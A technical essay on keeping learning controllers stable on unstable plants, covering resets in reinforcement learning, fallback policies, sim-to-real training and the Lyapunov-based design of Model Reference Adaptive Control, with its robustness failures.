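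Episodic methods assume less about the plant. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) note that the standard framework lets the agent draw a new starting state whenever it needs one. They model this as a probability ε of being reset at each step. The agent then returns to a starting state after 1/ε steps on average, whatever the plant does in between, so even a drone that crashes on every flight becomes recurrent.

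Joshi and Chowdhary are therefore right about what resets do. Their condition is too weak as stated, since the neglected queue also has a nonzero probability of returning. Their remark that real systems cannot be reset is too broad, because a person can reset a cube by picking it up, though it holds for an aircraft in flight, which is closer to the applications they have in mind.

### Growth that a short episode hides

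If the state of an unstable closed loop grows by 10% at each step, it reaches about 6.7 times its starting value in a 20-step episode (1.1²⁰) and about 190 million times that value in 200 steps. An agent that trains in 20-step episodes never encounters the larger states, so its policy may look imprecise rather than unstable. Its value network also has no data from the region where the plant would end up without resets.

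When resets occur at random times, the ergodicity assumption can hold even though the state has no bound, even on average. Suppose the same loop starts at 1 and returns there with probability 0.01 at each step. The process is ergodic, and the start recurs every 100 steps on average. But at a randomly chosen moment in a long run, the state is above 1,000 with a probability of about 48%, and its mean is infinite. The mean is finite only if resets occur more often than once every 11 steps on average.

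Sharma and colleagues put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. Many training set-ups also end an episode early when the state becomes bad enough. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026), for example, uses such termination rules to keep training stable. It assigns each simulated robot to fall recovery with probability 0.15, starts those robots in random poses and gives them three seconds to recover. Ending episodes early saves computing time, but the data then contain little about the plant's behaviour beyond the cut-off.

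A longer test would expose the 10% growth at once, so short training episodes need not lead anyone to deploy an unstable policy. But the test covers only the finished policy, not the learning transient.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much learning depends on resets. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated running cheetah and a simulated swimming fish, and varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply as resets became rarer. For the cheetah, the cause was largely numerical. Each value estimate builds on the next, so long episodes produce long chains of estimates. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps effectively fixed the problem. The same change did not help the fish, which has to reach a goal. Once there, it must swim away before it can practise again, and nothing in its reward encourages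 that.

### Learning to keep a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel require an exploring agent to be able to return. Similarly, a novice helicopter pilot flies low enough to land safely by shutting the machine down. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ. The agent must use the same return policy for every version of the environment it considers possible. For instance, if the way home is equally likely to be up or left, a way home certainly exists, but a policy that commits to one direction fails half the time.

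Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that is easier to check but excludes some safe policies. They tested this on real elevation data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. Their simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The ordinary explorer got stuck in one and reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 units with δ = 0.98 and by 35,975 with δ = 0.70.

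In this case safety improved exploration, because a trapped rover learns nothing more. But the rover began with a rough map, and the method needs a finite set of states and a probability distribution over possible environments. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers a similar guarantee that the agent can return, with less computation, but it still needs an initial set of states known to be safe.

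Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, replaced the map with a second learned policy. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the agent to the start. Before each forward action, the agent checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If returning is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, this value is roughly the probability of getting back to the start. When the value is too low, the agent aborts the attempt and switches to the reset policy. A person intervenes with a "hard" reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

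On a simulated puck-pushing task, this method matched the final reward of ordinary training with half the hard resets. For a cheetah running near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned a higher reward. In a ball-and-cup task, where every state is recoverable, an agent without a reset policy still failed to learn, because once it had caught the ball it earned the maximum reward by holding on to it. Resets are therefore useful even where there is no danger, because they make the agent practice the task again.

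The safety check is itself a learned value estimate and is unreliable early in training. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and received a manual reset. This is acceptable for a puck on the floor, but not for a drone that cannot survive a crash.

Sharma and colleagues later compared several such methods on six simulated tasks, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, and found mixed results. When inserting a peg, an agent with frequent resets succeeded every time, while the best of the others succeeded 2% of the time. When moving a mug around a table, the best method without frequent resets scored 0.98, while the agent with frequent resets scored 0.80. Starting from unfamiliar positions reduced that method's performance by 2% and the frequently reset agent's by 37%, because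 agents that are always reset to the same place learn little about the rest of the table.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, varied how easily an agent can undo its mistakes while keeping the task otherwise the same. In one experiment, a simulated arm repositioned an object on a table. As the goal moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object irretrievably lost rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets, while agents trained with resets never lost it. Adding a reachable shelf just below the edge did not change how often the object left the table, but the arm could then always recover it. This comparison is good evidence that irreversibility, rather than task difficulty, caused the failures.

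Shaik and Venkataraman explain the result with a product. If the risk of an irreversible mistake is ε_t at step t, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁)…(1 − ε_{n−1}). At a constant risk of 0.1% per step, 37% of agents survive 1,000 steps and about 0.005% survive 10,000. But they go too far in calling the collapse inevitable wherever an agent cannot completely avoid such mistakes. If the risk falls fast enough, the product stays above zero. With a risk of 0.01/t² at step t, counting from one, more than 98% of agents survive forever. A learner that becomes safer quickly can therefore work without resets if it survives the early steps.

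Their own safeguard estimates whether the agent can still return and takes over when the estimate is low. On a navigation task with a trap, it cut the share of trapped agents from 63% to zero when the trap was small, but only from 89% to 88% when the trap was large. A version with perfect information from the simulator kept every agent out of the large trap, so the failure there came from learning. In another task, a cube was already sliding towards the edge. The safeguard predicted falls very accurately but prevented almost none, because the arm could not reach around the cube to stop it, and the version with perfect information did no better.

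### A fallback policy instead of a reset

An agent does not have to learn how to recover by itself if the designer already has a stabilising policy. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) sets a threshold U on queue lengths. While the queues are below U, the agent explores and improves its policy. When they exceed U, the known stabilising policy takes over until they are short again.

The theory requires a Lyapunov function that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step whenever the fallback policy is in control and the longest queue exceeds some length. The fallback then makes the process recurrent using only actions that the server can take. A higher threshold U lets the agent learn in more states. Under further assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that the gap to the optimal average queue length shrinks as a polynomial divided by an exponential in U.

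This comes much closer to a boundedness guarantee than a learned reset does. The bound is probabilistic, since a burst of arrivals can push the queues past any limit, but it does not depend on what the agent has learned so far. The approach requires a known policy that works from every state beyond the threshold. Such policies exist for many queueing networks and need little knowledge of arrival rates.

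For an unstable plant, even choosing the threshold for the fallback requires knowledge of the dynamics. The broom x' = 3x + u with |u| ≤ 1 cannot be recovered once |x| exceeds 1/3, so a designer might have the fallback take over at 0.3. If the true coefficient is 4 instead of 3, the limit falls to 0.25 and the fallback takes over too late.

### Resets on real hardware

Learning on physical robots still depends heavily on resets, although machines now perform many of them. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), by Hu, Shi and colleagues, an industrial arm holds a 3.4 kg humanoid by elastic ropes while it learns to walk on a treadmill. When the humanoid leans too far or pulls too hard on the ropes, the arm lifts it back to a starting position. The arm also lowers gradually, giving almost no support by the end. Training on the real robot for 20 minutes about doubled the walking speed of a policy from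 simulation. In a separate task, the humanoid learned from scratch to swing from the ropes within 15 minutes.

These learning times are impressive, but the ropes and the arm kept the robot safe. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger arms, some of which can lift 600 kg, could do the same for full-size humanoids. No comparable arrangement exists for an aircraft.

Manipulation is easier because tasks can undo one another. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, ran a low-cost arm with two fixed policies, one that puts a cube in a tray and one that takes it out. Over 51 minutes they compared two rules for choosing the next attempt. Under the simpler rule, which was to try again whenever the cube was within reach, 79% of attempts succeeded and failures took up 27% of the running time. A person still had to step in when the cube ended up out of reach. Because the policies weren't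 learning, the experiment measures the time and human help that practice takes but not how much it improves a policy.

A partial reset can help too. Telrandhe and Sharma's placing policy failed all five attempts when each began where the last had ended, but worked again once the arm returned to a home position between attempts. *CRONOS* (2026) likewise finds that robots learn less efficiently with fewer scene resets, and that returning only the arm to its usual position recovers some of the loss without human help. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write the reset routines, including one that pulls a graphics card out of its slot so the robot can practise inserting it again.

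For continuing tasks, the question is increasingly how much time or damage a reset involves. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) points out that a designer can assign a penalty to resets and let the agent weigh it against reward. This makes sense when a reset takes a minute of someone's time, but if a failure would destroy the machine, no later reward can make up for the reset.

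### Training in simulation and freezing the policy

The main reply to Joshi and Chowdhary is that the controller need not learn on the real machine. Engineers can train the policy in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, then freeze it and deploy it. The learning transient then takes place entirely in software, and engineers need to check only the stability of one fixed closed loop.

This can work well on humanoid robots. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) notes that robots fell in 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition, and that 25 of those falls required human help. The paper describes a policy, trained in simulation, that lets a real Unitree G1 humanoid stand up from its back or its front on six kinds of terrain. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a single policy for walking, running, getting up and carrying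 on after a fall. It runs on a 64.5 kg humanoid with no further training on the robot.

These policies also weaken the case that real robots need resets. A fall used to be a state from which the robot could not return, but a robot that can stand up can recover by itself. This works partly because a humanoid usually survives a fall, and the same approach cannot make a crashed drone fly again.

If the policy is frozen after training, stability depends on how well the simulator matches the machine. Suppose training in simulation produces the policy u = −5x, which stabilises the broom x' = 3x + u. If the actuator later loses half its strength, the plant becomes x' = 3x + 0.5u, and under the same policy x' = 0.5x. The error then grows about twelvefold in five seconds, and the frozen policy cannot change its gain to correct it.

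Designers try to prepare for this with domain randomisation, training the policy across many simulated variants of the plant. A gain of 8 would survive the weakened actuator, because 3 − 0.5 × 8 is negative. But with ten measurements a second and a healthy actuator, any gain above about 20 makes the broom overshoot by more at each step. Hu and colleagues note that badly chosen randomisation produces policies that either fail to adapt or become too cautious. Some policies also estimate the plant's condition from recent measurements and adjust their output while their weights stay fixed. This can handle changes that resemble the training variants, but training doesn't guarantee that it will handle others.

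When a change falls outside that range, engineers can update the simulator and train again if they know what changed and have time. When an aircraft's control surface is damaged, there is no time to retrain. The controller has to adapt in flight, on a plant that may now be unstable and that nobody can reset.

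## How Model Reference Adaptive Control keeps the error bounded while it learns

Adaptive control began with autopilots for the high-performance aircraft of the 1950s, which flew in such varied conditions that constant gains suited only a small part of them. Engineers wanted autopilots that could retune themselves in the air, and Model Reference Adaptive Control (MRAC) grew out of this work. The designer chooses a reference model, a stable system that responds to commands the way the plant should. While the plant runs, the controller adjusts its own parameters using the tracking error e = x − x_m, where x is the plant's state and x_m is the model's state. The formula for this adjustment is the adaptive law.

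### The MIT rule

The first well-known adaptive law was the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues developed in 1958. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, write it for a controller parameter θ as

θ' = −g e ∂e/∂θ

where g is a positive number, the adaptation gain, that sets the speed of learning. This is gradient descent on e²/2. The last factor is the sensitivity of the error to the parameter, and since it usually depends on the unknown plant, designers have to approximate it.

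The rule can destabilise even a plant that is stable and almost completely known. Take

y'' + 2y' + y = bθr

where r is the command, b is the unknown strength of the actuator, and the controller multiplies the command by θ. The reference model is y_m'' + 2y_m' + y_m = r, so the right value of θ is 1/b. For a fixed θ, y is bθ times y_m once the starting transient has died away, so the sensitivity is b·y_m. With b absorbed into g, the MIT rule becomes θ' = −g e y_m.

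Now let b = g = 1 and hold the command at a constant R, so that y_m settles at R. Combining the equations gives

e''' + 2e'' + e' + R²e = 0

and its solutions all decay only if R² is below 2. With a command of 1, the error dies out. With a command of 1.5, it oscillates with growing amplitude, and with a command of 2 the amplitude doubles about every 4.4 seconds. A smaller g would help, but the limit on g depends on b, which the designer doesn't know, and on the command, which changes during flight.

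Because the plant takes time to respond to a change in θ, the rule keeps pushing θ in the same direction after it has passed the right value, which causes the instability. Annaswamy and Fradkov likewise attribute the instability to phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, called the rule popular but "heuristically based", noted that certain inputs could make even simple systems unstable, and proposed using Lyapunov's method instead.

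### Choosing the Lyapunov function first

*Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design* (Lindorff and Carroll, 1972) credits Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first designs of this kind. These researchers reversed the order of work by first writing down a Lyapunov function V that contains both the tracking error and the parameter error, then differentiating it and choosing the adaptive law that cancels every term of unknown sign. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the MIT rule used only part of a Lyapunov function, because its cost function contains the tracking error but not the parameter error.

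The balanced broom shows the whole procedure. The designer knows that the plant has the form x' = ax + u but does not know that a = 3. The other ingredients are

reference model: x_m' = −2x_m + 2r

control: u = −kx + 2r

With k = 5, the plant would obey x' = −2x + 2r, exactly like the model. The ideal gain is therefore 5, but the designer cannot calculate it without knowing a. Subtracting the model from the plant gives the error equation:

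e' = (3 − k)x + 2x_m

e' = −2e − (k − 5)x

The second line follows from x_m = x − e. The term −2e shrinks the error. The other term is the gain error multiplied by the state, and it could have either sign. Now choose

V = e²/2 + (k − 5)²/(2g)

and differentiate:

V' = e e' + (k − 5)k'/g

V' = −2e² + (k − 5)(k'/g − e x)

The designer can't evaluate k − 5, but can make the bracket it multiplies equal to zero. That requires

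k' = g e x

which is the adaptive law. It uses only measured quantities, and it leaves V' = −2e², which is never positive.

Suppose the controller starts with no feedback at all, k = 0, and with the plant and the model in the same state, so e = 0. Then V starts at 25/(2g) and cannot rise. Since e²/2 is part of V,

|e(t)| ≤ 5/√g for all t ≥ 0.

For g = 10 the error never exceeds 1.58, and for g = 100 it never exceeds 0.5. The same argument shows that k stays between 0 and 10. If the command is bounded, then x_m is bounded, and so are x = x_m + e and the input u. The adaptive loop therefore stays bounded from the start, even though the initial controller on its own would let the broom fall.

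In a numerical solution with g = 10, a command of 1 and everything starting at rest, the error grows at first because the gain k is too small to stabilise the plant. The growing error makes k rise faster, and k passes 3 after about half a second. Shortly afterwards the error peaks at about 1.2, inside the bound of 1.58. k overshoots to about 7.7, then oscillates and settles at 5. The speed of learning here depends on the error, whereas the learner described earlier raised its gain by one unit per second regardless of what the broom was doing, and its error grew ninetyfold.

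For the first half second, the gain k would not stabilise the plant if it were frozen at its current value, but the proof doesn't require it to do so at every moment. V can still fall during that time because it includes both the error and the gain's distance from 5. As k approaches 5, the gain term shrinks by more than the error term grows.

Increasing g tightens the bound but makes the error oscillate faster. Near the final state, with a command of R, small errors have the characteristic equation λ² + 2λ + gR² = 0. For R = 1 and any g above 1, they decay like e^(−t) and oscillate at √(g − 1) radians per second. Raising g from 10 to 100 makes the oscillation more than three times as fast but does not make it die out any sooner. Lindorff and Carroll describe the same effect for larger commands, where the response becomes more oscillatory although the design cannot become unstable. On real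 hardware, fast oscillation can excite dynamics that the model leaves out.

Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, derive both the MIT rule and the Lyapunov-based law for a first-order plant like this one, and the only difference is that the MIT rule filters some signals first. On the broom, the MIT rule would give k' = g e s, where s is a smoothed version of x with s' = −2s + x, and the smoothing comes from the approximate sensitivity. Because s is not x, the two terms no longer cancel in V', and this proof of boundedness no longer applies.

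### Several states

Most plants have several states, and several things about them may be unknown. A common form is

x' = Ax + b(u + wᵀφ(x))

where x is now a list of numbers, A is a known matrix, b is a known vector, φ(x) is a list of known functions of the state, and w is the list of unknown constants that weight them. (The superscript T turns a column into a row, so wᵀφ is a weighted sum.) For an aircraft, φ might contain the angle of attack and its square. The unknown effect wᵀφ(x) appears inside the same bracket as u, which makes it a matched uncertainty: it enters where the control input enters, so the input could cancel it if w were known.

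The controller uses an estimate ŵ in place of w:

u = −Kx + Lr − ŵᵀφ(x)

The designer picks K and L so that A − bK = A_m and bL = b_m, the matrix and vector of the reference model x_m' = A_m x_m + b_m r. The error equation has the same shape as before:

e' = A_m e − b(ŵ − w)ᵀφ(x)

The square e² no longer works in V, because a stable system with several states can move further from zero for a while before it returns. V instead uses a weighted square, eᵀPe. The weights P come from the Lyapunov equation

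A_mᵀP + PA_m = −Q

where the designer chooses Q, a symmetric matrix for which eᵀQe is positive whenever e is not zero. Lindorff and Carroll quote Lyapunov's theorem that this equation has exactly one solution P with the same property if A_m is stable, and none if it is not. For the broom, A_m = −2, so P = 1 corresponds to Q = 4. Now take

V = ½eᵀPe + ½(ŵ − w)ᵀΓ⁻¹(ŵ − w)

where Γ is a matrix of adaptation gains. Differentiating and cancelling as before gives

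ŵ' = Γφ(x)eᵀPb

V' = −½eᵀQe

The plant that the MIT rule destabilised can serve as an example. Its error has two components, e and e', and choosing Q as twice the identity matrix gives

P = [3 1; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The adaptive law becomes

θ' = −g(e + e')r

The main change replaces e with e + e'. Including the rate of change e' lets the controller respond to where the error is heading, which compensates for the plant's delay. With a constant command R, the loop is now stable for every R and every positive g. If b = g = 1, θ starts at zero, and the plant and model start in the same state, V limits |e| to 0.71 whatever the command.

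So far the argument shows that the error stays bounded, but not that it goes to zero. V' depends only on e, so it is zero whenever e = 0, even if the parameters are wrong, and the strict condition for asymptotic stability fails. Barbalat's lemma completes the proof. It states that a function tends to zero if it has a finite integral over all future time and is uniformly continuous, which roughly means that its spikes don't keep getting sharper. A finite integral alone is not enough, because pulses of height 1 that last 1/n² seconds at the nth second have a finite total area, yet the function keeps returning to 1.

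For the broom, V falls at a rate of 2e² and can never become negative, so the integral of e² over all time cannot exceed V(0)/2. This limit is 0.625 when g = 10 and both k and e start at zero. The error's rate of change, −2e − (k − 5)x, is bounded because e, k and x are bounded. So e² cannot have ever-sharper spikes, and because its integral is finite, the error tends to zero.

### What the proof assumes

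Each cancellation in the proof relies on something the designer must know or arrange.

First, the designer must know the structure of the plant. The unknown effect has to be a sum of known functions φ(x) with constant weights. Any part of the true effect that φ can't represent, such as a missing cubic term, acts on the plant like a disturbance. Later designs use neural networks to supply φ when the designer doesn't know the right functions.

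The uncertainty must also be matched. In the plant x₁' = x₂ + wx₁, x₂' = u, the unknown term wx₁ acts on x₁ but the input u acts only on x₂, so u cannot cancel wx₁ directly. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe backstepping, a technique from the late 1980s that relaxes this condition by designing the controller one state at a time.

The law uses every component of e, so the controller has to measure the whole state. The problem is much harder when it can measure only an output y. *Lessons from Adaptive Control* (Annaswamy, 2023) reports that researchers established stability for linear plants in this case only in 1980. The standard results require knowing the number of states, the number of integrations between input and output, and the sign of the control effect. They also require stable zeros, meaning that the plant's hidden internal states stay bounded when the controller holds the output at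 zero.

If the strength of the control effect is unknown, the designer must still know its sign. Consider the failure from the previous section, where the broom's actuator loses half its strength and the plant becomes x' = 3x + 0.5u. The controller now needs a second adjustable gain, l, on the command:

u = −kx + lr

k' = g e x

l' = −g e r

The fault changes the ideal gains from k = 5 and l = 2 to k = 10 and l = 4. Suppose it occurs when the error is zero and both gains have their old values. If the gain errors in V are weighted by the actuator's strength, 0.5, then |e| ≤ √(14.5/g), which is 1.2 for g = 10. If k were fixed at 5, the error would grow without limit.

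If the fault reversed the actuator, the same law would make the instability worse. For x' = 3x − u with no command and the model at rest, x and k each make the other grow faster. Starting from x = 0.1 and k = 0 with g = 10, the state reaches infinity in just under one second, whereas with no control it would only reach about 2 by then. The sign matters in the derivation because V' contains the control effect times e x, and a law with the wrong sign doubles this term instead of cancelling it.

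Finally, the proof assumes no disturbance, no unmodelled dynamics and no limit on the input. These assumptions fail to some extent on every real machine.

The adaptive law keeps the broom bounded for any constant a, but the bound 5/√g depends on the ideal gain, which depends on a. If the designer knows only that a lies between 0 and 4, the ideal gain is at most 6, so the guaranteed bound, starting from k = 0 and e = 0, is 6/√g. Without a range like this, the designer knows that a finite bound exists but can't calculate it before switching on the machine.

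### Zero error with the wrong parameters

The proof shows that e tends to zero, but it does not show that the parameters become correct. Suppose the command is zero, the reference model rests at zero, and the broom starts at a small tilt x₀ with k = 0. Then e = x, and the loop obeys x' = (3 − k)x and k' = gx². Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the final gain exactly:

k = 3 + √(9 + gx₀²)

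With g = 10, a starting tilt of 0.1 leads to a final gain of 6.02, and a starting tilt of 1 leads to 7.36. The broom ends upright in both cases, but the gain does not settle at 5. Once the broom is upright, x is zero, so the law k' = g e x stops changing the gain. The final gain depends mostly on how far the broom tilted along the way.

With the gain on the command fixed at 2, a constant command would reveal this error, because only k = 5 holds the broom at the commanded position. When both k and l are adjustable, however, a constant command of 1 isn't enough, because any pair with k − l = 3 and k above 3 holds the broom at 1. The controller might settle at k = 4 and l = 1, which gives x' = −x + r. That loop reaches the right position at half the intended speed, and the tracking error returns as soon as the command changes.

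To guarantee that the parameters converge, the signals that multiply them must vary enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov define a bounded list of signals φ(t) as persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI

over every time window of length T, where I is the identity matrix. The condition means that in every window the signals reveal errors in every direction of parameter space. With the command held at 1, the signals x and r both settle at 1. They then reveal errors in the difference k − l, but not an error that changes k and l by the same amount. Bernhardsson and Åström give the usual way to count: a constant signal can identify one parameter and a single sine wave two. If the command is a sine wave, x lags behind r, and the controller can tell the two gains apart.

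In *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*, Patil (2026) restates persistent excitation in machine-learning terms. The squared prediction error for each measurement curves in at most one direction of parameter space and is flat in the others. Persistent excitation holds exactly when the loss summed over each window is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Patil adds that Lyapunov analysis gives boundedness and tracking without excitation, but parameter convergence needs excitation in the data.

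Even with excitation, learning can be slow. With g = 10, a small gain error in the broom takes about 20 seconds to shrink to 37% of its size when the command is 0.1, and about one second when the command is 1.

The parameters can stay wrong, but this is mostly not a problem for tracking. Annaswamy gives the example of an aircraft whose fast pitching motion is open-loop unstable, where an adaptive controller improves performance despite "imperfect learning". For safety, this is the most valuable part of the result, because the guarantee applies before the controller has learned the plant and even if it never does. Correct parameters still help, because they let the controller follow a new command without another transient. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that persistent excitation also makes the loop more robust to disturbances.

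However, good control tends to remove the variation that learning needs. Under the fixed policy u = −5x, a plant x' = ax + bu obeys x' = (a − 5b)x, so the data determine only that a − 5b = −2. The true broom, with a = 3 and b = 1, fits the data, but so does a plant with a = 8 and b = 2, and even a stable plant with a = −2 and b = 0, on which the actuator has no effect. Bernhardsson and Åström show the same ambiguity for sampled systems. To resolve it, the controller has to move the plant in ways that tracking alone does not require.

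The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in 1960. An ideal controller would probe the plant to learn about it and act cautiously while its estimates are uncertain. Calculating the best balance between probing and caution is usually impractical, because the controller must track a probability distribution over all the states and parameters. Most MRAC designs therefore put stability first and learn from whatever excitation the commands provide, sometimes adding a test signal.

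### The adaptive law and a policy-gradient step

Both adaptive control and reinforcement learning change parameters in response to measured performance. To compare them directly, give a reinforcement learner the same policy with random exploration, u = −kx + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². One standard policy-gradient step and the adaptive law are then:

| | Adaptive law | Policy-gradient step |
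|---|---|---|
| Update | k' = g e x | k ← k − (α/σ²) Σ G ξ x |
| Speed of learning | adaptation gain g | learning rate α |
| Measure of performance | tracking error e at this moment | return G from this step onwards |
| Effect of k on the input | proportional to x | proportional to x |
| How the update gets its direction | sign of e x, given the sign of the control effect | correlation between exploration ξ and return |
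| Timing | continuous | after a batch of steps or an episode |
| Condition that the update must satisfy | V' ≤ 0 | none on the plant's state |

Both formulas multiply a learning rate, a measure of performance and the state x, but they differ most in how they find the right direction to change k. Suppose the broom is at x = 1 while the model is at 0.5. The error is positive, so the adaptive law raises k immediately, because the designer has built in the fact that more feedback pulls the broom back. The reinforcement learner receives only a return, which doesn't show which way to change k. It has to try random pushes and find out which ones come before higher returns, with the risks described earlier for an unstable plant.

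The difference is not that one method uses gradients and the other does not. Annaswamy and Fradkov show that the adaptive law is also gradient descent, but on an unusual loss. For the broom, this loss is

L = d(e²/2)/dt + 2e² = −(k − 5)e x

This loss measures how much faster the error energy is changing than it would under the ideal gain. Its derivative with respect to k is −e x, so a gradient step is k' = g e x, which is the adaptive law. The MIT rule uses gradient descent to reduce the size of the error, whereas this law uses it to reduce a loss that includes the plant's dynamics.

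Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, find many such parallels and also compare the guarantees. Machine learning often measures an online algorithm by its regret, the extra loss it accumulates compared with the best fixed parameters. For regression with squared error, the usual analysis of online gradient descent bounds regret by a multiple of the square root of time, while the adaptive-control analysis bounds it by a constant. The limit of 0.625 on the broom's total squared error is a constant bound of this kind. A constant bound is stronger, but it relies on a correct model structure and noise-free data, which the standard regret analysis does not require.

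Both fields also need varied data. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, note that the convergence proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. This requirement resembles persistent excitation, but Q-learning's main guarantee, convergence, depends on it, while MRAC needs excitation only to identify the parameters.

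MRAC requires a reference model. Sutton and colleagues point out that in many control problems, working out which trajectory to follow is a large part of the task, perhaps the most important part. The designer of a two-legged robot may be unable to specify how each limb should move, but can easily specify that the robot should go forward without falling or damaging itself. Reinforcement learning can start from such a goal, whereas MRAC needs a person or another algorithm to turn the goal into a reference the plant can follow.

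## Where the adaptive guarantee fails and how it was repaired

Engineers learned in the late 1970s and early 1980s how much the adaptive proof depends on the absence of disturbances, neglected dynamics and input limits. A disturbance too small to matter for a fixed controller can slowly cause an adaptive one to fail.

### A gain that never stops growing

Take the plant x' = x + u + d, where d is a disturbance and the target state is zero. With u = −kx and an adaptation gain of 1, the adaptive loop is

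x' = x − kx + d

k' = x²

If d = 0, the earlier proof applies. The function V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/2 has the derivative V' = −x², so x and k stay bounded and x tends to zero.

Now suppose the state fades as x = (1 + t)^(−2/5). The second equation becomes k' = (1 + t)^(−4/5), and starting from k = 5 it gives

k = 5(1 + t)^(1/5)

which grows without limit. The first equation then determines the disturbance, since d = x' − x + kx:

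d = 5(1 + t)^(−1/5) − (1 + t)^(−2/5) − (2/5)(1 + t)^(−7/5)

Substituting it back verifies this, because the first term of d cancels −kx, the second cancels x, and the third is x'. The disturbance falls steadily from 3.6 to zero, and the state also goes to zero, but the gain goes to infinity.

With the disturbance, V' = −x² + xd, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d, as it always does here. V' contains no term in k that would bring the gain back down, and k' = x² can't be negative, so every error raises the gain, whatever its cause. Engineers call this parameter drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain it as a form of wind-up, because the adaptive law integrates the error and a persistent disturbance keeps increasing the integral.

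A huge gain does harm on a real machine, though not in the exact model. A controller that measures ten times a second destabilises this plant once the gain k exceeds about 20, which it reaches after 1,023 seconds, or 17 minutes. Under a constant disturbance d, the state stays near d/(k − 1), so (k − 1)³ grows at a rate of 3d². A disturbance of 1 takes about 38 minutes to raise the gain from 5 to 20, and a disturbance of 2 takes a quarter of that time.

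### Fast dynamics that the model leaves out

Every machine has fast dynamics that its model omits, such as actuator lag or a structure that flexes. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how little of this it takes to break an adaptive loop. Their plant was

y' = −y + 2v

v'' + 30v' + 229v = 229u

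The signal v follows u with a heavily damped lag of about 0.13 seconds, but the designer knows only the first line and believes that v equals u. The reference model is y_m' = −3y_m + 3r, and the controller is u = k_r r + k_y y. Without the lag, the ideal gains would be k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1. The simulations started from k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, which give a stable loop even with the lag, as does any fixed k_y between 0 and about −17.

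The loop went unstable in two ways. In the first, the command was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. At that frequency, about 2.6 cycles a second, the lag shifts the response by half a cycle, so a correction meant to oppose the error reinforces it. The oscillation and the gains grew steadily, and the loop diverged within the 20-second simulation, while the gains were still in the range that would have been stable if held constant. A slightly larger command at 8 radians per second did not make the loop diverge.

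The second way was drift. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t on the measured output, the output seemed to settle while k_y slowly drifted, and after several hundred seconds the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. Rohrs and colleagues found no frequency of sinusoidal disturbance at which any of their systems with a constant command avoided drift. For a constant disturbance, the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, as in the scalar example. Filtering the output only delays the instability, because a weaker disturbance still causes drift.

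An earlier version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), had caused more alarm. It reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths and concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. That result is hard to reconcile with the inverse-square rule, under which disturbances that small would take about a trillion times as long as ordinary ones to cause instability. The 1985 version uses disturbances between 0.1 and 3, and accepts adaptive control where a stable backup controller or some other safety net is in place.

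### How much a varied command helps

In a reply printed directly after the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but blamed the commands. Under a constant command, a whole line of values for the controller's two gains works equally well, and a disturbance moves the gains along that line until the neglected lag matters. A sinusoidal command determines both gains if it is slow enough to avoid the neglected dynamics and large enough to outweigh the noise. When the designer can't choose the command, Åström applied what he called the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data." The controller can monitor how informative its signals are and, when they are poor, add a test signal or stop adapting.

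Rohrs and colleagues reasonably answered that the command that destabilised their plant was sufficiently exciting by the usual measure. The excitation must also be at low frequencies and dominate everything else, so they regarded it as one side of a delicate trade-off.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a later result by Narendra and Annaswamy, from 1986, that makes "large enough" precise. The loop stays bounded if the excitation in the reference model's state exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. For the broom x' = 3x + u with the reference model x_m' = −2x_m + 2r, that constant is 1/2, so with a steady command of 1 the loop stays bounded under any disturbance below 2. With a command of zero, as in the drift example, the result gives no guarantee if there is any disturbance.

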